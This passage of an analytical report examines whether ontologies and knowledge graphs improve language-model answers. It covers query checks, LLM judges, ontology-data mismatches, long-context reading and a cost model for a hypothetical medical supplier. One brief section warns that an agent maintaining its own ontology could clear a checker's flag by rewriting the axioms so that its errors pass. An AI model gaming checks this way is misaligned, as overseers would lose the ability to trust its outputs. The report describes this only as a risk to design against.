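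The false alarms did little harm. After a flag, the model got one more attempt, and it usually kept an answer that was already right. Acting on the published ontology's flags fixed 28 wrong answers and spoiled five right ones, a net gain of 23 in 3,383. The message sent with each flag identified the rule that the query had broken. Replacing it with "Please re-check your answer" fixed fewer wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones, with no detectable difference in overall accuracy. This suggests that some of the Query Check's success with the insurance questions may have come from giving GPT-4 another try.

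The language model judge read the question, the query, the results and the answer. It caught more than twice as many wrong answers as the published ontology did, with about as many false alarms. But retrying the answers it flagged fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 right ones wrong. A false alarm from the judge was much more likely than one from the ontology to make a model abandon a right answer, so a judge like this may be more useful for alerting a person than for prompting a retry.

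The Query Check's first six rules beat random flagging by about seven points. All eight rules together flagged 90% of correct answers, probably because the other two forbid queries from returning identifiers, which many of these questions ask for.

All these figures come from generated questions, most of which the models answered correctly. Sonnet got only 12% of 170 human-written UniProt questions right. On these questions, the published ontology's check beat random flags by about nine points, and the judge by about 12. On similar questions about Rhea, the ontology's check was no better than chance.

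### Ontologies that contradict their own data

To find out why an ontology written by experts would flag so many correct answers, two people examined 32 of these false alarms, from four public graphs, without knowing which model had produced the answers. They agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 cases the query used a term that the data contains but the ontology doesn't declare, and in the other 11 the check had treated a missing fact as false.

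The gaps between an ontology and its data can be large. Rhea's ontology omits four properties that its data uses between 15,000 and 90,000 times each. UniProt's ontology declares that a certain maximum is a floating-point number, but all 139 values in the data are integers. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94% used identifiers that were not in the ontology, mostly renamed versions of terms it did declare.

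Such mismatches can persist for years because most of them don't prevent anyone from querying the data or cause an OWL reasoner to report an error. They become a problem when someone uses the ontology as a test that answers must pass. Correcting the names alone may not help. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms in the private graph to the ontology, the share of correct answers that were flagged rose from 56–73%, depending on the model, to 70–85%, presumably because more of the ontology's rules then applied to the data.

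An ontology derived from the data avoids most of these false alarms, but the experiment's design favoured it. The software built it to accept any pattern that occurs at least five times in the graph. Many of the artificial faults were swaps chosen from its record of what occurs together, so they nearly always produced patterns missing from that record. It caught more of these swaps than the published ontology did, but for swaps between closely related terms the difference was too small to confirm. It also missed more than nine out of ten of the models' real mistakes.

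A derived ontology also reproduces any errors in the graph, which these tests could not show because they took the data as correct. If the medical supplier's clerks had entered five valves as buyers of pumps, the derived ontology would include parts as possible buyers of pumps. An expert's axiom that only clinics buy things would expose the mistake. Orzechowski and colleagues sensibly suggest that publishers compare the derived and expert-written ontologies before each release, since a disagreement means that either an ontology or the data needs attention.

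Neither kind of ontology can detect a query that fits every axiom but answers a different question, such as which clinic bought the fewest pumps instead of the most. Orzechowski and colleagues made 245 such changes to queries, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum or counting duplicates only once. Neither the published ontology nor the derived one caught any. The language model judge caught all 41 that it was given, because it also had access to the question. The researchers then had two people classify 64 real wrong answers that had passed every check. The two agreed that 21 had followed the wrong path through the graph and that 13 had the wrong filter or scope.

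### Using the ontology before the query exists

If checks come too late and cover too little, the ontology might be more useful before the model writes the query. Just putting it in the prompt has mixed results. In the UniProt tests, Sonnet scored 95.6% with no ontology and 95.2% with the published one, while the much weaker Gemma 4 rose from 15.7% to 44.4%. The ontology derived from the data raised Gemma to 52.7%. Across all seven models, it did about two points better than the published one.

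The strongest result for guidance comes from *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in October 2026. Its system, also called AgentOnto, builds an ontology from a company's database, documents and worked examples, and uses it to plan an analysis, check the plan and turn it into a database query. In a test using GPT-5.6 Terra, the system correctly handled 87.5% of 606 requests about world development statistics and American air quality, against 55.0% for the best of four other systems using the same model.

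A second experiment held the ontology fixed and varied how the model used it:

| What the model used | Correct | Wrong answers given as if valid |
|---|---|---|
| Database definitions in the prompt | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| Business documents in the prompt | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| Ontology in the prompt | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Ontology used to plan, check and build the query | 95.9% | 5.5% |

The last two rows had the same ontology and database, so the 44-point gap comes from how the system applied the knowledge. That agrees with Ai's result on the insurance questions. The step from documents to ontology is less convincing, because it gained 24 points on air quality but lost about two on development statistics.

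AgentOnto's ontology is closer to a semantic layer than to a set of OWL axioms. It contains entities and relationships, formulas for metrics with the conditions for using them, and mappings to database columns. About a quarter of the requests were unanswerable or needed clarification, and the four rival systems tried to answer nearly everything, so a large part of AgentOnto's lead in the first experiment may come from not trying to answer such requests. Nobody tested the same planning and checking with definitions in plain documents. Some of the developers work for Omaha AIGC, and customers already use the system, so they had an interest in the result.

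*SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) uses actual domain axioms. The system explores a graph step by step, and software hides any relation whose declared domain doesn't fit the current item. At Pump X, for example, it would hide "bought", because only clinics buy things, so the model couldn't write the relation backwards, with the pump as the buyer. Removing the filter lowered the average F1 score on five sets of Wikidata questions by five points.

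Wikidata's own declarations contributed less than that figure suggests. Zhang and Tsuda removed different shares of them on four of the question sets. The average was 48.6 with all the declarations and 46.1 with none, but it was lower with half or three-quarters of them than with none. When a declaration is missing, SAGA estimates it from examples in the data, which may explain why it still worked without them. The filter also hid 38% of the relations that the correct queries needed, because the declared domains were too strict or used a different class hierarchy. Zhang and Tsuda also tested the Query Check's repair method, which beat a single attempt at writing the query on eight of their nine question sets but was well behind SAGA on all nine.

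Formal detail mattered even less in *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026). The system gives a model example questions paired with queries, and a summary of which classes and relations occur in the data. Removing the examples hurt performance most. Removing the class information hurt performance on a company's graph that the model had never seen, but hardly affected it on DBpedia, which the model partly knew from training. Removing the ranges of the relations made no noticeable difference on either graph.

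These studies strongly support using clear names and descriptions, and definitions that software applies without leaving the choice to the model. They give much weaker support for axioms themselves. Domain and range axioms helped SAGA a little but worked poorly as checks on UniProt, and the insurance tests did not separate the axioms' effect from that of a second attempt. None of the studies tested the elaborate reasoning that OWL was designed for, so that reasoning may have benefits they could not show.

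The comparisons that found large gains for ontologies also share a weakness. Usually, someone had written down useful knowledge, such as what "AG" meant or how to calculate a metric, for only one of the two systems. Fitch and Kurtz mostly avoided this, but they tuned only one of their systems. For the medical supplier, the useful knowledge might be that "bought" includes leased pumps but not returned ones. The supplier could record that rule in an ontology, a semantic layer or a ready-made database view. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect different answers from the three, provided that software applies the rule every time.

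## Does the advantage last as models improve, and does it repay its cost?

A company that builds a knowledge graph or an ontology pays most of the cost at the start and hopes to use the result for years. Someone has to keep it up to date during that time, and newer models may stop making the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

### Recall of rare facts

In 2023 people were already asking whether language models would replace knowledge graphs. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Meta, tested how much the models knew with 18,171 simple questions drawn from DBpedia and from databases of films, books and academic papers. The study ranked the entities by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The least popular group contained more than 99.9% of the films. GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of the questions about the most popular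 entities and 19% of those about the least popular. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it gave the name of Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and GPT-4 did so more often for rare entities. As a result, it gave fewer wrong answers about them (16%) than about popular ones (23%).

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has measured the same abilities since November 2025 with harder questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no access to search. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The best score was 33 when GPT-5.5 was current, and it is 54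 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

Two leading models have similar published net scores, meaning the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, but very different error rates. Claude Fable 5.1 was right 68% of the time and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong about 22% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and only 11% of its responses that weren't right were wrong answers. If c is its percentage of right answers and w its percentage of wrong ones, then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c), so it was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%.

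| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, *Head-to-Tail* | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The last row is rounded. GPT-4 had different and easier questions, and its partly wrong answers counted as wrong.)

The difference matters to anyone adding a graph, because software can look a fact up when the model says it doesn't know, but a wrong answer triggers no search. Newer models don't always do better at this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declined less often than its predecessor. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

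Making models larger may not help much more with public facts, because the best models already store most of them. Calderon and colleagues tested storage by giving a model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears and asking for the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63% of those from rarely read pages. Reasoning first raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the rarely read ones.

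Even with reasoning, the leading models failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts despite having stored them. The tests exaggerate this failure a little, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it answered all four versions of a question. Still, the results suggest that a graph of encyclopedic facts is becoming less useful to a model that has time to reason.

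### Reading everything instead of selecting

If a model can read all of the supplier's records at once, nobody has to choose which ones to give it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests and the model must return the reply to one of them. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%.

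GraphWalks is closer to the supplier's problem. It fills the prompt with a list of links, and the model must find the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. When the model only had to find points with a direct link to a given one, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens. Models can therefore follow many links just by reading them, though a database query would answer all of these questions correctly at almost no cost.

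Real documents are harder, because the links are in prose, tables and drawings. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of 100 tasks based on professional documents, with a median input of 87,000 tokens. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every requirement on 30.7% of the tasks. The test includes only tasks that at least two leading models had failed, so models would do better on typical documents, and stronger models have come out since. In the wider catalogue, 71% of the tasks needed at least two steps of reasoning and 12% needed ten or more. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on some long-prompt tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

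Even so, reading everything can work better than dense retrieval. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, studied news questions that each depended on two to four facts. The top ten retrieved passages included at least one necessary fact for 82% of questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%. In another test, each question was about one of eleven research papers, and models received either all eleven in full or a few retrieved paragraphs. All five leading models did better with the full papers, by 5 to 13 points out of 100, although the test had only 38 answerable questions. One problem for retrieval was that a question might mention "Smith et al.", while a paragraph taken out of a paper doesn't show who wrote it.

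A graph can record who wrote each paper, but the full text already includes that, so these results weaken the case for using a graph when the records fit in a prompt.

Many collections are too large to fit in a single prompt. The 609 news articles in Banerjee and colleagues' first test come to 1.2 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra accepts about 1.05 million, according to AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Cost is another limit. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, so a prompt with 250,000 tokens of records costs $2.50 per question, or about 25 cents if the software can reuse a copy that OpenAI has already processed. A small supplier could afford that, but a large one would still have to select its material with a graph or some other kind of search.

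### What training cannot supply

Even a new model lacks private and recent facts. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out on 1 September 2026 with knowledge up to June. Training also can't supply a definition that the supplier hasn't agreed on, or a source that nobody kept.

Keeping such records will remain necessary however good models become. But a stronger model can get more out of plain documents and tables, so the form of the records matters less. In RAGSearch, graphs had a smaller lead with the larger models, which is weak evidence for this.

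### What it costs to build a graph

In 2018 the computer scientist Heiko Paulheim estimated that hand-built graphs such as Cyc and Freebase had cost $2 to $6 per fact, while automatically built graphs such as DBpedia had cost 1 to 15 cents. At those rates, 50,000 facts would cost the supplier $100,000 to $300,000 to enter by hand, or $500 to $7,500 to generate automatically.

Language models have made extraction easier to set up, but it can be slow. In 2024 Microsoft's GraphRAG took 281 minutes to process about a million tokens of podcast transcripts. Later that year Microsoft announced LazyGraphRAG, which leaves most of the model's work until somebody asks a question. According to Microsoft, preparing a collection this way cost 0.1% as much as with GraphRAG. Some of that saving is lost when people ask questions.

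Updating a graph costs more than just processing the new text. A new contract may use another name for Valve V, which somebody has to match to the existing entry. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, the contract can also change which entities belong together, so the model may have to rewrite the summaries. Human work is still the expensive part. The expert who matched 115 terms in a private graph to its ontology took three hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $2.60 per term, in the same range as the cost of Paulheim's hand-built facts.

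### Language models as ontology builders

Language models can do part of an ontology editor's work. *RAG and Ontologies for Information Retrieval*, by Gajderowicz, Bhardwaj and Fox, describes DRAGON-AI, a system that helps the editors of biomedical ontologies. It finds existing terms similar to a new one and gives them to a language model as examples. The model then drafts the new term's definition and its relations to other terms in the ontology's style, and the editor works from that draft.

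Results for whole ontologies are less reliable. According to Salovsky and Gorshkova, one group of researchers found that good prompts could produce ontologies comparable to those of novice engineers, though quality varied and errors were frequent. Another group, they report, found that models could reliably tell whether one scientific topic was broader than, narrower than or the same as another, which helps align two vocabularies. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) similarly summarize earlier work as showing that models do well on basic tasks but are often unpredictable on advanced ones, such as judging an ontology's quality.

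Their own experiment, on two small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, replaced part of a model's internal state for Amsterdam with the corresponding part for Australia. If the model stored classes separately from other facts, it should then classify Amsterdam as a country but still place it in the Netherlands. The best methods often changed the class, but they also disturbed other facts. A model that classifies Amsterdam correctly may therefore not store its class separately, though much larger models may differ.

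Salovsky and Gorshkova say that most later errors begin when software identifies entities and assigns them types. It may confuse a thing with a class, miss an alias, or choose the wrong domain or range. At the supplier, a model might read "Pump X, serial number 4471" and record Pump X as a single machine when the graph needs a product model. Every later sale of Pump X would then appear to involve that same machine. Having other models vote on each triple, as Stephen and Jha did, catches some errors, but all the models can make the same mistake.

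### Can an agent maintain its own ontology?

Salovsky and Gorshkova argue that a language model can build and update an ontology automatically, and their design adds information from the system's own answers to the ontology. Suppose a user asks what is inside Pump Y, and the model guesses Valve V because similar pumps contain it. Software extracts the triple (Pump Y, contains, Valve V) from the answer. The triple breaks no axiom, so the system adds it to the trusted graph. The next time a user asks, the model finds the triple and cites it as a record.

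How far such errors spread depends on how quickly somebody corrects them. Let w be the number of wrong facts in the graph, and suppose that n more get past the checks every month. Each wrong fact already there leads the agent to store r others, and people remove a share d of the wrong facts. A month later, the number is

w_next = (1 + r − d) w + n

If d is larger than r, the number settles at n/(d − r). With invented values of n = 40, r = 0.1 and d = 0.2, it settles at 400. If people remove only 5% a month (d = 0.05), the number grows without limit. Automatic checks can reduce n, but the check based on UniProt's published ontology caught fewer than a fifth of the wrong answers.

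Letting the agent change axioms is riskier. If it records a valve as the buyer of a pump and a checker flags the error, the agent can clear the error by changing the axioms so that parts can buy things. The checker will then accept every similar mistake. Gajderowicz and colleagues describe a loop in which a model predicts missing links in a graph and then trains on facts inferred from the enlarged graph, so a wrong prediction could affect later ones. It is safer to let the agent propose changes but require a source other than its own answers for each new fact and a person's approval for each new axiom.

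Salovsky and Gorshkova did not follow the loop over time. Their only numerical test used the Tower of Hanoi. An ontology raised the success rate from 26.3% to 33.3% with three disks and from 33.3% to 45.5% with five. It made no difference with four disks or with six, where the rate stayed at zero. They don't report the number of runs. The model solved the five-disk puzzle more often than the much easier three-disk one, which suggests that chance played a large part.

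### When would the supplier's graph pay for itself?

A worked example shows which costs matter most. The token prices here are OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, and the other figures are assumptions.

The supplier has 10 million tokens of records. Repeated instructions double the input to 20 million tokens, and the model writes 3 million tokens of facts. At $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, the model costs $200 + $150 = $350. Staff spend 200 hours agreeing definitions, merging names and checking facts, which costs $20,000 at $100 an hour. The building cost B is therefore $20,350, and the model accounts for less than 2% of it.

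Without the graph, an agent reads 100,000 tokens per question over several searches, which costs $1.00. With it, the agent reads 10,000 tokens, which costs 10 cents. Suppose that the graph also prevents two wrong answers in every hundred, roughly the lead that Han and colleagues found on multi-hop questions, and that each wrong answer wastes $50 of staff time. This adds 0.02 × $50 = $1.00, so the saving per question s is $1.90. The graph pays for itself after

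B / s = 20,350 / 1.90 ≈ 10,700 questions

If the staff ask 1,000 questions a month, the graph repays its cost in 11 months, ignoring upkeep. With a monthly upkeep cost u, it takes B / (1,000s − u) months, and the graph never repays its cost if upkeep is at least as large as the monthly saving.

| Situation | B | s | u | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records never change | $20,350 | $1.90 | $0 | 11 |
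| A tenth of the records change monthly, taking 10 hours of staff time | $20,350 | $1.90 | $1,035 | 24 |
| The same, but a better model halves the saving | $20,350 | $0.95 | $1,035 | Never |
| The same, but the better model also cuts staff time by three-quarters | $5,350 | $0.95 | $285 | 8 |

A better model therefore makes the graph less useful but cheaper to build. In this example, the graph is most worth its cost in the last row, where models do most of the checking. That result holds only if the staff can trust the models' work, and the studies of generated ontologies don't yet show that they can.

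The cost of a mistake matters more than any of this. If a wrong answer means recalling the wrong pumps at a cost of $5,000, a graph that prevents two wrong answers per hundred questions saves an average of $100 per question and pays for itself after about 200 questions. But graphs can also cause mistakes. In tests by Han and colleagues, HippoRAG 2 was about 10 points worse than plain search at recognising questions that the documents couldn't answer. If the supplier's graph were 10 points worse on those questions and two points better on the rest, it would cause more errors than it prevented if more than a sixth of the questions had no recorded answer.

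The supplier should also compare the graph with a cheaper alternative. If adding "contains Valve V" to the page on Pump X, or setting up a database view, would prevent the same mistakes for $5,000, the graph's other benefits must be worth the extra $15,350.

### Evidence from companies that use graphs

LinkedIn ran one of the few controlled trials in a working business. In 2024 its researchers described a system that turns past customer service tickets into a graph, linking the parts of each ticket and connecting related tickets. They randomly assigned half the customer service team to use the system, while the other half continued to search by hand. The median time to resolve a problem was five hours with the system and seven without it.

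The researchers were reporting on their own system, but LinkedIn doesn't sell graph databases, and a randomized trial is much better evidence than a customer's testimonial. Most other published claims of saved money or time come from companies that sell graph software or advice about it, and they seldom include a comparison group. But LinkedIn's trial measured the benefit of the whole system, including the language model that wrote the answers. LinkedIn would have needed a third group, using the same model with plain search over the same tickets, to measure what the graph added.
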